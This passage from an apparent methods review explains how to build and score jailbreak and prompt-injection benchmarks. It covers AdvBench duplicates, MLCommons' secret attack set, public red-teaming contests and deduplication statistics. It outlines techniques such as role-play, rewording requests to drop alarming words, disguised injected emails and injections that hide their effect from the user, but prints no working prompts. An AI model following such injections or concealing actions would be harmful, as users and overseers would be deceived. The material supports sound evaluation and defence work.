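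Even so, judge errors are very unlikely to explain most of the increase. If a third of the successes on rewritten AdvBench requests were judge errors, the ASR would still be about 58%, or 15 times the original figure. The exact percentages are uncertain, but it seems clear that these models were much easier to persuade with the rewritten requests.

Golchin and Wetter say that even attackers with minimal skill rarely use alarming words. They cite earlier work on security and machine learning, but they don't compare the lists with a log of real attacks. A practised attacker probably does avoid such words, but someone who is angry, curious or new to chatbots might well type the request plainly, and a model should refuse those people too.

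Zou and colleagues chose AdvBench requests that most models would refuse when asked directly, to measure how well an attack could overcome the refusal. A low success rate on the plain requests is therefore the expected baseline. Golchin and Wetter's rewriting is itself a jailbreak, and they present it as one. Their result is a strong reason not to treat refusals of plain requests as evidence of robustness, but a weaker objection to studies that combine the same requests with good attacks.

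The result also covers only part of HarmBench, because Golchin and Wetter used the 200 standard requests, which follow AdvBench's style, and left out the ones with context. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that attacks succeed more often on requests with context. For example, GCG succeeded against the smallest Llama 2 model on 34.5% of standard requests and 58.0% of those with context. A tester who wants more realistic requests could start with the ones that include context.

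### A benchmark with secret attacks

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, takes the requests for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 from outside the AdvBench family and keeps the attacks secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the benchmark in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

The researchers began with about 12,000 public practice prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' test of how models respond to harmful requests without a jailbreak. They sent these to 12 models and kept prompts that drew an unsafe reply from at least two, favoring those that most models handled safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy, 264 in total. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe replies, but it also means that the prompts aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

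The 12 attacks come from academic papers, reports by practitioners and community submissions. Maple and colleagues sorted known attacks into eight categories by how they work, and used at least one from each. They tried different settings of each attack on three models and kept the most successful settings. In the benchmark, each model receives the requests with and without an attack, and the increase in unsafe replies under attack is the model's "resilience gap".

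Across eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download), the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, excluding one attack that the judge could not handle. The change varied widely between models. The rate rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models but fell for three of the five larger ones. These larger models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies.

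The rate of unsafe replies also varied by type of attack. It was 35.7% for role-play and templates, and 32.8% for attacks that wrap the request in a structured format. Encodings, direct commands to override the rules, and small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. A benchmark with more role-play and fewer encodings would have had a higher overall rate on the same models.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues tested it on replies that people had labelled, and it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark's own replies, because a model that never misbehaved would then have an expected score of 37.9%, twice the measured average under attack. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge, so the judge's accuracy in the actual test is unclear. Maple and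 colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

### What secrecy gains and costs

MLCommons publishes its selection method, its scoring rules and the judge's error rates. It withholds the names of the specific attacks, the final prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge.

The main benefit of an attack set curated by researchers is that, if it is kept private, developers can't train on the exact prompts or tune their models to score well with the judge. HarmBench asks developers not to tune on its 410 test requests, but the requests are public, so nobody can enforce this. JailbreakBench also publishes successful attack prompts. After their release, the success rate of its GCG prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%. On GPT-3.5, it had been between 44% and 50%, depending on where the requests came from. Chao and colleagues attribute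 the drop to safety patches. If the patches blocked only those particular prompts, the models would score better without being much safer against new ones.

Keeping the attack set secret also keeps tested attacks away from people who want to use them. This matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

The protection is only partial, because the attack methods are mostly public and the 264 requests come from a public set of 12,000. A developer could train a model against the public methods and the full set of requests without knowing which ones the benchmark uses. Such broad training would at least be more likely to generalise than training on a short list of known prompts.

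The main drawback is the loss of outside scrutiny. Researchers found the near-copies and alarming words in AdvBench by reading it, but they can't read the MLCommons prompts without permission. For example, they can't check whether a reworded attack is still a request for the same harm, which was one of the doubts about Golchin and Wetter's study. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. That is useful, but a few approved reviewers will probably find fewer faults than if anyone could check.

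A version of Qwen 2.5 7B helped generate one of the attacks and was also among the eight models tested, which may have made it look weaker than it is. Maple and colleagues discovered this overlap after running the test and disclosed it, with a calculation showing that it would not change the model's grade. Readers could not have detected the overlap from the published results without that disclosure.

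Keeping the prompts secret also limits which models the benchmark can cover. Version 1.0 leaves out closed models, in part because sending the prompts to a company's servers would reveal them to that company, and because some companies' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. The results therefore don't include the strongest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Chao and colleagues instead publish their prompts so that others can reproduce results and train better defences. Both are good reasons, and a test can have some of the advantages of each approach by keeping a public part for practice and a private part for scoring, as AILuminate already does. If a model does much better on the public part than on equally difficult private prompts, its developer has probably trained on the public ones. MLCommons plans to draw requests for later versions of the jailbreak benchmark from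 AILuminate's private part.

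## Using attacks collected in human competitions

Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training on its exact prompts, but its attacks still come mostly from methods that researchers already know. To find new methods, an organiser can put a model online, set a goal, invite the public to attack it, and use the messages people send as an attack set. The film studio, for example, could offer a prize to anyone who gets its chatbot to reveal an unreleased ending, and save every message the contestants send.

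### Six collections

In HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, people tried to make a model abandon its task and output a set phrase. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player guards a pretend bank account. The player writes instructions telling a model to say "access granted" only in response to a secret code, and other players try to make it say this without knowing the code. A successful attacker steals some of the defender's in-game money.

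In Gandalf, a game from the security firm Lakera, players try to extract a password from a chatbot that has different defences at each level. More than a million people have played it since May 2023. The public dataset comes from a research version that Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran for about five weeks in 2024 and described in *Gandalf the Red* (2025).

The other three collections involve agents. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people emailed a simulated inbox and tried to make the owner's assistant send a message that the owner had not asked for. Teams competed for cash in two phases, the first from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025 and the second, with stronger defences, from 13 March to 17 April 2025.

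Gray Swan ran the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), contestants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, for example by getting a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. They could attack through the chat or through data the agent read.

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed, with $40,000 in prizes, 13 models and 41 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

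| Collection | When | Size |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | More than 600,000 attacks |
| Tensor Trust | 2023 | 563,349 attacks, 294,680 of them distinct |
| Gandalf, research version | October to November 2024 | 279,675 prompts from 15,448 people |
| LLMail-Inject | December 2024 to April 2025 | 461,640 submissions from 839 people, 208,095 of them distinct |
| AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge | March to April 2025 | About 1.8 million attempts from almost 2,000 people |
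| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Late 2025 | 271,588 attempts from 464 people |

### How the rules shape the attacks

Competitors write whatever attacks the game rewards. A password game mostly collects ways of getting a secret out of a model, such as asking for a poem that contains it. These attacks are useful for testing the studio's chatbot, which has a secret to keep, but less useful for testing a shopping agent.

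A competition to make a model print a set phrase rewards tricks for getting that phrase printed, such as asking the model to run code that outputs it. Toyer and colleagues tested whether tricks from their game work for other goals. They adapted three promising attacks to request a joke that ChatGPT, Claude and Bard had refused to tell. One attack reliably worked on all three chatbots, but the other two did no better than irrelevant text. Some attacks from such a game can therefore be adapted to other goals, but testers have to check which ones.

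A competition's scoring affects where people spend their time. LLMail-Inject had 64 "sub-levels", each combining a model, a defence and an inbox. A sub-level's value fell by 15% each time a team solved it, so one that ten teams had solved was worth less than a quarter of one that a single team had solved. This pushed teams towards the hardest defences. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge gave some prizes for the total number of successes, which rewards using one good attack as often as possible, and others for being the first to break a model, which rewards new ideas. A prize for the shortest successful prompt would produce a collection of short prompts, even though most real attackers have no reason to be brief.

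When a competition has levels, they affect who writes the attacks. Every player tries Gandalf's first level, but only those who have beaten all the earlier levels reach the last one, so the attacks on Gandalf's strongest defence come from a small, skilled group.

Levels also make it hard to tell how difficult each task is. In LLMail-Inject, the inbox held two emails on the first level and ten on the second. Against an LLM-based detector, successful teams needed an average of 677 submissions before their first success on the first level and 225 on the second. Teams may have done most of their learning on the first level and then reused what worked. Or a longer inbox may make the assistant easier to mislead, as Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest for one of their two models.

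Live feedback lets people fix one problem at a time. LLMail-Inject contestants couldn't see the assistant's reply, but the website told them whether their email had reached the assistant, evaded the detector, triggered the email tool, and produced the right recipient and text. Some contestants sent ordinary text to see how the defences would respond. An LLM labelled the roughly 170,000 distinct prompts from the first phase and classified about 9,500 as not attacks and another 24,000 as unclear. Anyone who replays the full record without filtering out these prompts will count the model's correct behaviour on them as resistance to attack.

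Hiding the models' names makes comparisons fairer. The Arena gave each contestant a different set of made-up model names and in effect chose the default model at random, so contestants couldn't all target a famous one. But anonymity made it harder for them to use a particular model's known weaknesses, whereas a real attacker often knows which model a product uses.

### The Arena's funnel

Contestants in the Arena saw how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts.

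| Stage | Number | Compared with the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| People | 464 | |
| Attempts | 271,588 | 585 per person |
| Submissions | 67,634 | 24.9% of attempts |
| Successes | 8,648 | 12.8% of submissions |

The overall attack success rate is 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues use the per-attempt rate, which seems the better choice because people rarely submit an attack that has obviously failed. They removed exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed character still counts as a separate attempt.

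The choice of denominator also affects the attack success rate (ASR) in the Agent Red Teaming Challenge. Dividing its 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* defines the ASR per user session, and a session can presumably include several attempts.

In the Arena, the ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were leading models in late 2025, but their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the figures are a poor guide to choosing a model now.

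Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest. It faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, equal to the model's overall ASR, we would expect at least one success in about 30 scenarios. The successes were concentrated in fewer scenarios, as in Anthropic's coding test. A company whose agent does a task like one of those 13 therefore has more reason to worry than the 0.5% suggests.

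The requirement to hide the attack also changed the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases. When Opus 4.5 carried out the harmful action, its reply met the other criteria only 24% of the time. If the Arena had counted the harmful action alone, Gemini's ASR would have roughly doubled and Opus's would have roughly quadrupled, making Gemini's ASR about 8 times that of Opus rather than 17 times.

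The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in 10 of the 13 models and asked vendors to disable their safety filters. The rates are therefore weak evidence about products that use step-by-step reasoning or safety filters.

### Why the rate is not a property of the model

A per-attempt ASR from a contest is an average over the people who took part and what they chose to do. If different people had entered, the same model could have had a different ASR.

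Contestants vary greatly in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one. In LLMail-Inject, teams that beat the LLM detector needed an average of 506 submissions, with a standard deviation of 948.

Effort is just as uneven. The 50 most active participants in the Arena made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each, while the other 414 made about 80 each. A very active contestant can lower a model's ASR by repeatedly failing on a hard scenario, or raise it by using a reliable trick in as many scenarios as possible.

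A model's ASR can also depend on when it joined the competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming Challenge late, when contestants had already practised on other models, which may have inflated its ASR. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena only for the second of its two main waves, so its ASR may be inflated for the same reason.

Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a "team success rate", the share of teams attempting a sub-level that eventually solved it. Each team counts once, however many submissions it makes. On the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat the LLM detector and 17% beat all the defences combined. The rate still depends on which teams choose to try, and it does not show how much work a success took, so it is best to report the number of attempts too.

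Dziemian and colleagues agree that the Arena's absolute rates do not measure security in deployment, but they argue that the ranking reflects differences between the models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, the models with higher ASRs had not attracted more attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the contest. This is good evidence that the large differences are real, such as the 17-fold gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, which uneven effort is unlikely to explain. Uneven effort could more easily explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, because groups of attackers of similar size can still differ in skill or persistence.

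### Comparing systems with and without a defence

Differences in skill among contestants can make a useful defence look harmful. Suppose the studio runs its chatbot with and without a detector, and lets contestants choose which version to attack. The detector halves everyone's chance of success. If beginners mostly choose the easier version while experts choose the harder one for its larger prize, attacks can succeed more often against the version with the detector.

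| Version | Beginners' attempts | Experts' attempts | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 900, of which 4% succeed | 100, of which 40% succeed | 7.6% |
| Detector | 100, of which 2% succeed | 900, of which 20% succeed | 18.2% |

The overall ASR is more than twice as high with the detector, even though the detector helps against both groups.

The numbers above are invented, but something similar may have happened in Gandalf. Pfister and colleagues randomly gave players either a general chatbot or one limited to a narrower task, such as summarising text. The summarising version was harder overall. With GPT-3.5, for example, players solved an average of 1.27 levels on it, compared with 1.95 on the general chatbot. Yet among players who reached the final level, 6.3% beat it in the summarising version, compared with 2.9% in the general one, probably because the harder version had already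 eliminated more of the weaker players.

To compare defences more fairly, Pfister and colleagues shuffled the order of three middle levels, each with a different defence, so that no defence always came last. Players who reached these levels had all passed the same earlier ones.

Another option is to hire testers and tell them what to attack. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers each attacked ten combinations of a system and a task. They succeeded 36.2% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, 11.7% against a version with extra training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked that version's output. The workers made more attempts per task against the two stronger systems, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the lower rates. But a hired group is smaller than a public contest can be, and may include fewer exceptional attackers.

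Defences also affect the attacks that people write. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the organisers ran the assistant even on emails that a detector flagged. The assistant called its email tool in response to about 19% of these emails, but only 4% of those that no detector flagged. Part of the gap arises because harmless test messages rarely trigger a detector. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also see a trade-off between evading a detector and controlling the assistant. Attacks written to evade a detector may therefore make an undefended model look safer than it is.

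### What human attackers add

Competition attacks are useful mainly because people adapt to the system they are attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked published defences. Together, they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, including some where automated search failed. One of these defences, Spotlighting, marks which text the model should trust. The static attacks in AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1% against it, but contestants found 265 attacks that worked.

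People also find attacks that look like ordinary messages. One successful email in LLMail-Inject reads like a message from a stressed colleague asking for a small favour and offering pizza and beer in return. It contains none of the explicit commands to ignore previous instructions that are common in framework probes. A detector that looks for such commands would probably miss it, and one strict enough to flag it might also flag many honest requests between colleagues.

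The second phase of LLMail-Inject shows this adaptation over a longer period. The organisers blocked attacks that had succeeded in the first phase, along with close paraphrases of them, so contestants had to find new ones. They tested the original text classifier on emails from both phases that had triggered the assistant's email tool. It caught 60% of those from the first phase and 43% of those from the second, so the new attacks were harder to recognise from their wording. However, an early version of another detector, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity, caught 76% of the first group and 90% of the second.

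The ideas behind contest attacks can also remain useful after the original prompts stop working. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 types and write 500 new attacks based on them. Without revision after failures, 90 of these worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. An organisation that can't afford to run a contest could use the same method to write attacks for its own system.

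### How contestants differ from real attackers

Contestants often know more than real attackers do. In the Arena, they could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take. HackAPrompt showed contestants the defence they had to beat. LLMail-Inject's organisers explained how each defence worked, although they withheld the assistant's instructions and the name of its email tool. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV usually has none of this information.

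Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the Arena's rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong. The extra information makes each attack easier, but the average also includes attempts by beginners and people who were only experimenting. A skilled attacker with less information could still succeed more often than the average contestant.

Organisers also choose the contestants' goals, and they often pick goals that are easy to check. In three of LLMail-Inject's four levels, contestants had to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a particular address, and only the fourth level involved stealing information. Real attackers choose goals that benefit them, and they can abandon a difficult target for an easier one. They can also use threats and obscenities, whereas LLMail-Inject's rules banned violent and offensive content.

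Contestants copy attacks that work. Tensor Trust players could see the attacks that others had used on their accounts, and the best ones spread quickly. In the first weeks, most players asked the model for access. Many then switched to a role-play in which the model was a talking door, and later to a rare string of characters that exploited a quirk of GPT-3.5. Of the two, the role-play is the one that might work on other models. The Arena's winning attacks also include groups of near-copies, so the number of successes overstates the number of distinct ideas.

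### Choosing which part of a collection to use

Most testers won't want the full record of a contest, because it includes failures, experiments and repeats. In Tensor Trust, some of the recorded "attacks" are just access codes that players had already extracted. Organisers therefore often publish smaller selections, and how they choose the attacks affects any score based on them.

Toyer and colleagues made two benchmarks from the first 127,000 attacks in their game. One has 775 attacks for gaining access without the code, and the other has 569 for extracting the code. They kept only attacks that worked on at least two of three reference models, which almost guarantees that those three models score badly.

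LLMail-Inject offers more choice of attacks because its organisers released everything, including which stages each email passed. About 29,000 distinct prompts triggered the email tool, and about 3,000 of these also evaded the defences. The larger group is a reasonable test of how many working attacks a detector catches. The smaller group is a harder test, but it favours detectors that differ from those in the contest, because every attack in it has already evaded one of the contest's defences.

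Gray Swan keeps most of its attacks private. Its benchmark from the Agent Red Teaming Challenge has 4,700 attacks, and the one from the Arena has 2,679, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Only 44 of the Arena attacks were collected against Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because few attacks on Opus succeeded. The Arena benchmark therefore consists mostly of attacks that worked on less robust models.

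The public can download 95 of the Arena's attacks. All of them worked against the open model Qwen, but none worked against the closed models in the researchers' tests. The attacks are useful for checking that a test setup works, or for testing an open model of similar strength. If a newer closed model resists all 95, that is little evidence of robustness, because the closed models of late 2025 resisted them too.

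## Counting how many different attacks a set contains

Many of the attacks in a set can be repeats. Tensor Trust recorded 563,349 attacks but only 294,680 distinct inputs, and Mazeika and colleagues counted 58 different requests among AdvBench's 520. Repeats make a score less certain than its sample size suggests, and they can also change the score.

The number of different attacks in a set depends on whether we count goals or tricks. In an attack on the film studio's chatbot, the goal might be to learn the ending of an unreleased film, and the trick might be the bedtime story. Using the same bedtime story to ask about 50 films gives 50 different attacks if we count goals, but only one if we count tricks. Testers should count goals if they want to know which secrets are protected, and tricks if they want to know which ones the chatbot resists. Attacks that share a template or idea form an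 attack family.

### Finding the copies

The quickest step is to remove exact copies. A program computes a hash of each text and keeps one text per hash. A hash is a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost always different for others. A single extra space changes the hash, so near-copies remain. Ignoring spaces and capital letters removes some of these, but some attacks work through odd spacing or characters, so the original texts are worth keeping too.

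The tester also has to decide where to look for copies. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues removed copies only within each combination of model and scenario, so a text sent to ten models counts ten times. That makes sense for comparing models, but the Arena's 271,588 attempts therefore contain a smaller number of different texts.

Comparing the words in two texts finds lightly edited copies but misses paraphrases and translations. One common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number that appear in either. "Tell me how the film ends" and "Tell me how the new film ends" share six words out of seven, for a score of 0.86. "Reveal the final scene" asks for much the same thing but shares only one word out of nine with the first text, for a score of 0.11.

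Word overlap can also group together attacks with different goals. Two prompts that share a template of 180 different words and each add 20 of their own score 0.82, even if one asks for a film's ending and the other for a customer's address. The number of comparisons is also a problem for large sets. AdvBench's requests form 134,940 pairs, but Tensor Trust's distinct inputs form about 43 billion. Sets that large need a shortcut such as MinHash, which estimates the overlap from a short summary of each text.

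Testers can find many of the paraphrases with embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Testers usually compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. They then choose a threshold and group texts whose similarity exceeds it.

Dziemian and colleagues used this method to look for successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. They linked attacks with a similarity above 0.8 and found five groups. The largest had 63 near-identical attacks, all from one person, and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The other four had between 6 and 19 attacks, and three of them each came from a single person. The search left out groups confined to one or two scenarios, so the Arena probably contains more repetition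 than these five groups.

Embeddings also make mistakes, partly because they reflect the topic as well as the trick. A bedtime story and a plain request for the same ending may fall into one group, while two attacks that use the same bedtime story to ask for unrelated secrets may not. Embeddings tend to miss requests hidden in a code, and a text embedding can't capture a request hidden in an image. Simple linking can also create chains, where A resembles B and B resembles C, so all three end up in one group even when A and C have little in common.

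Someone therefore has to read the groups to find texts that the software joined wrongly. Reading a sample of pairs just below the threshold also helps, because copies that the software missed won't appear together in the groups.

### How the threshold changes the count

There is no standard similarity threshold for calling two texts copies. Golchin and Wetter found that just over 11% of AdvBench requests had at least one near-copy elsewhere in the list at a threshold of 0.99, over 45% at 0.95, and about 89% at 0.85. In a same-sized sample of school maths problems, just over 6% had a near-copy at 0.85.

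This comparison may slightly overstate AdvBench's duplication, because its requests are short and often begin the same way, which can raise the similarity between requests for different things. But HarmBench, whose standard requests follow AdvBench's style, had only 16% duplicates at 0.85, so style probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

The size of the set matters too, because each text in a larger set has more chances to resemble another. Golchin and Wetter drew a sample of maths problems to match the size of each list. At 0.85, about 6% of the problems had a near-copy in the sample matched to AdvBench, and 3.5% in the one matched to HarmBench. A fair comparison of duplication in two attack sets therefore needs samples of equal size.

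In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) built a set of attacks on models that read images. They merged requests from four benchmarks and added 747 about child safety, for a total of about 8,060. A similarity threshold of 0.90 removed about 240 of these. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.80 would have flagged 376 and 661. The researchers kept 0.90 because the groups at 0.80 often contained requests with different meanings.

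The Arena analysis used a threshold of 0.8, which was too loose for PHANTOM. The two studies used different embedding models, one to find shared templates and the other to find repeated requests. A threshold from one study is therefore only a starting point for another.

### Unique items and redundant items

Gallivanone and colleagues also measured repetition among the finished attacks, using a different statistic from Golchin and Wetter's. They kept one prompt from each group and counted the rest as redundant. If |C| is the number of prompts in group C, and N is the total number of prompts, the redundancy rate is

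100% × Σ(|C| − 1) / N,

where the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose ten prompts form a group of four, a group of three and three single prompts. The redundancy rate is (3 + 2)/10 = 50%, which leaves five different prompts. By Golchin and Wetter's measure, only three are unique, because every member of a group counts as a duplicate.

AdvBench's 11% therefore means that about 57 of its 520 requests have no near-copy at 0.85, not that the list has only 57 different requests. The other 463 could form anything from one large group to 231 small ones, so the list has between 58 and 288 different requests by this measure. The count by Mazeika and colleagues is at the bottom of that range, while Golchin and Wetter kept 207 requests for their experiments after removing near-copies. A tester who reports how many different requests a set contains should also give the rule used to count them.

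The redundancy rates in PHANTOM were much lower:

| Attacks | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the analysis | 11.58% | 9.59% | 8.91% |
| Made against Qwen3.5-27B | 12.86% | 12.65% | 12.55% |
| Made against Kimi-VL | 7.20% | 4.34% | 3.30% |

The rate for Qwen3.5-27B hardly changes with the threshold, so nearly all of its redundant prompts are very close copies. The rate for Kimi-VL falls by more than half, so many of its copies are looser paraphrases, and a person should check whether they are the same attack.

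These rates cover only two of PHANTOM's five attack methods, which account for about 15,000 of its 47,524 attacks. Two of the other methods send a fixed instruction and put the harmful request in an image, so comparing only the text would have shown almost 100% redundancy for them. Low redundancy in the text doesn't mean that the tricks are varied, since all the attacks come from the same five methods.

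### A set built around one request

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of repetition while testing jailbreak detectors. Every prompt in one released set of attacks contained the same request, and the prompts differed mainly in a string of characters at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 requests, keeping the template and the strings, and ran a detector called MTK on both versions. MTK looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity, so its results depend on the model.

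The table gives the share of attacks that MTK caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary inputs. It also gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random ordinary input. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Caught, one request | Caught, 850 requests | AUROC, one request | AUROC, 850 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 0.942 | 0.940 |
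| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.850 | 0.745 |

The share of attacks caught barely changed, so the original set had not been misleading about that. But the AUROC fell clearly on Llama 3 and Vicuna, which means the single request had made MTK look better at separating attacks from ordinary inputs than it was. Only rebuilding the set could show which figures would change.

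The new set is still less varied than its 850 requests suggest. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the string at the end, MTK's detection rate rose from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama 3. On these models, the shared string affected detection far more than the request did. Many of the requests are also near-copies, because 520 of the 850 come from AdvBench.

### How much information the copies add

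A copy usually adds some information, but less than a new attack would. The effective sample size puts a number on this. Suppose a set has n prompts in equal groups of m, and each prompt succeeds with probability p. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, each outcome has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let r be the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group. The number of successes in a group then has variance

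mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ²(1 + (m − 1)r).

The first term comes from the m separate outcomes, and the second from the correlations between them. If the n/m groups are independent, the number of successes in the whole set has variance nσ²(1 + (m − 1)r). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the attack success rate (ASR):

σ²(1 + (m − 1)r) / n.

The ASR from k independent attacks would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

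k = n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

If r = 0, copies are as informative as new attacks and k = n. If r = 1, all the prompts in a group succeed or fail together, so k = n/m, the number of groups.

For example, suppose AdvBench's 520 requests form 58 equal groups of about nine, and r = 0.8. At an ASR of 5%, when one request succeeds, another from its group succeeds 81% of the time. The 520 requests then estimate the ASR about as precisely as 70 independent ones would. The usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/k), grows from 1.9 to about 5.1 percentage points as k falls from 520 to about 70.

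| Correlation within groups (r) | Effective sample size | Margin around a 5% ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 1.9 points |
| 0.3 | about 150 | 3.4 points |
| 0.8 | about 70 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 58 | 5.6 points |

A margin of 5.1 points around 5% would include negative rates, which are impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this and runs from about 2% to 13%, or from 3.4% to 7.2% if the tester ignores the copies. A second model with an ASR of 10% would look clearly worse under the narrower interval but not under the wider one.

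The value of 0.8 is an assumption. Testers can estimate r from their own results by checking how often prompts in the same group have the same outcome, but they can't do this if every attack fails. The value of r may also differ between models. Real groups vary in size, so m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, which gives large groups more weight.

A tester can also estimate the margin of error without choosing a value for r. *SoK* reports a test of the same 100 harmful requests on 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence. Results for the same request are likely to be related, so the researchers drew 100 requests at random, allowing repeats, and kept all the results for each request together. They did this 10,000 times, recalculating the rates each time, and used the spread of those rates as the margin of error. A tester can do the same with attack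 families in place of requests, although the margin will be unreliable with only a few families.

### Scoring by prompt and by family

Near-copies of an attack can bias a score, and widening the margin of error doesn't correct that bias. Suppose the studio tests its chatbot with 100 prompts. Ninety are variants of one role-play, and the chatbot blocks them all. The other ten are different attacks, and five of them succeed. The ASR is 5% if each prompt counts once, but 45% (5 out of 11) if each family counts once.

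Copies can also make a system look weak. If the role-play works every time and everything else stays the same, the ASR is 95% by prompt but 55% by family.

| Role-play variants that succeed | Other attacks that succeed | ASR by prompt | ASR by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 5% | 45% |
| 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% | 55% |

In the second case, fixing one role-play would lower the studio's score by prompt from 95% to 5%. Its score by family would fall from 55% to 45%, which better reflects how much work remains. With r = 0.8, the formula for unequal groups gives these 100 prompts an effective sample size of about 1.5, because one family almost entirely determines the score by prompt.

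Often only some of a family's variants succeed. If 9 of the 90 variants work, the studio can give the family a score of 10%, which makes the overall ASR 46%. It could instead count the family as a success because at least one variant worked, which makes the ASR 55%. The second rule works like a per-goal rate, so it gives large families more chances to succeed. Trying the same number of variants from each family would make the second rule fairer.

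In their main test, Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on 12 jailbreak families, with between 19 and 500 prompts each on Llama 2. MTK caught 57% of the attacks on average when each family counted equally, but 51% when families were weighted by their number of prompts, because it was worst at catching two of the largest families. On the other three models, the two averages differed by less than one percentage point.

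Scoring by family depends on how testers define a family. Three of these 12 families use the same method, persuasive rewording of a request, with a different model writing the rewordings in each. Combining them would leave the Llama 2 average at 57%, but a similar choice could change the score in another set. Testers can check by calculating the score with both groupings.

Scoring by prompt is still appropriate when the number of copies matches how often the system will face each attack. If 90% of the hostile messages the chatbot receives use the same role-play, then 5% is a good estimate of how many will succeed. But the number of copies in an attack set usually depends on how someone built the set. The near-copies in AdvBench, for example, are weak evidence of how often people make those requests.

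### Reasons to keep copies

One objection to removing near-copies is that rephrasings test consistency. A chatbot may refuse to reveal an ending when asked one way but reveal it when asked another, and a tester who kept only the first wording would miss this.

Golchin and Wetter argue that one response from a model is enough to judge its robustness to each group of duplicates. This seems too strong, since models answered far more of their requests after the rewriting that removed alarming words. The rewriting changed the requests much more than near-copies differ from each other, but it shows that a model may respond differently to the same goal when the wording changes.

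The objection is a good reason to keep rephrasings, but not to count each one as a separate attack. A set designed to test consistency would have the same number of rephrasings for every request and would vary them on purpose. AdvBench repeats some requests many times and includes others only once. A tester can keep all the rephrasings, score by family, and report separately how often outcomes differ within a family, because a family in which 1 of 20 variants succeeds is a different problem from one in which all 20 do.

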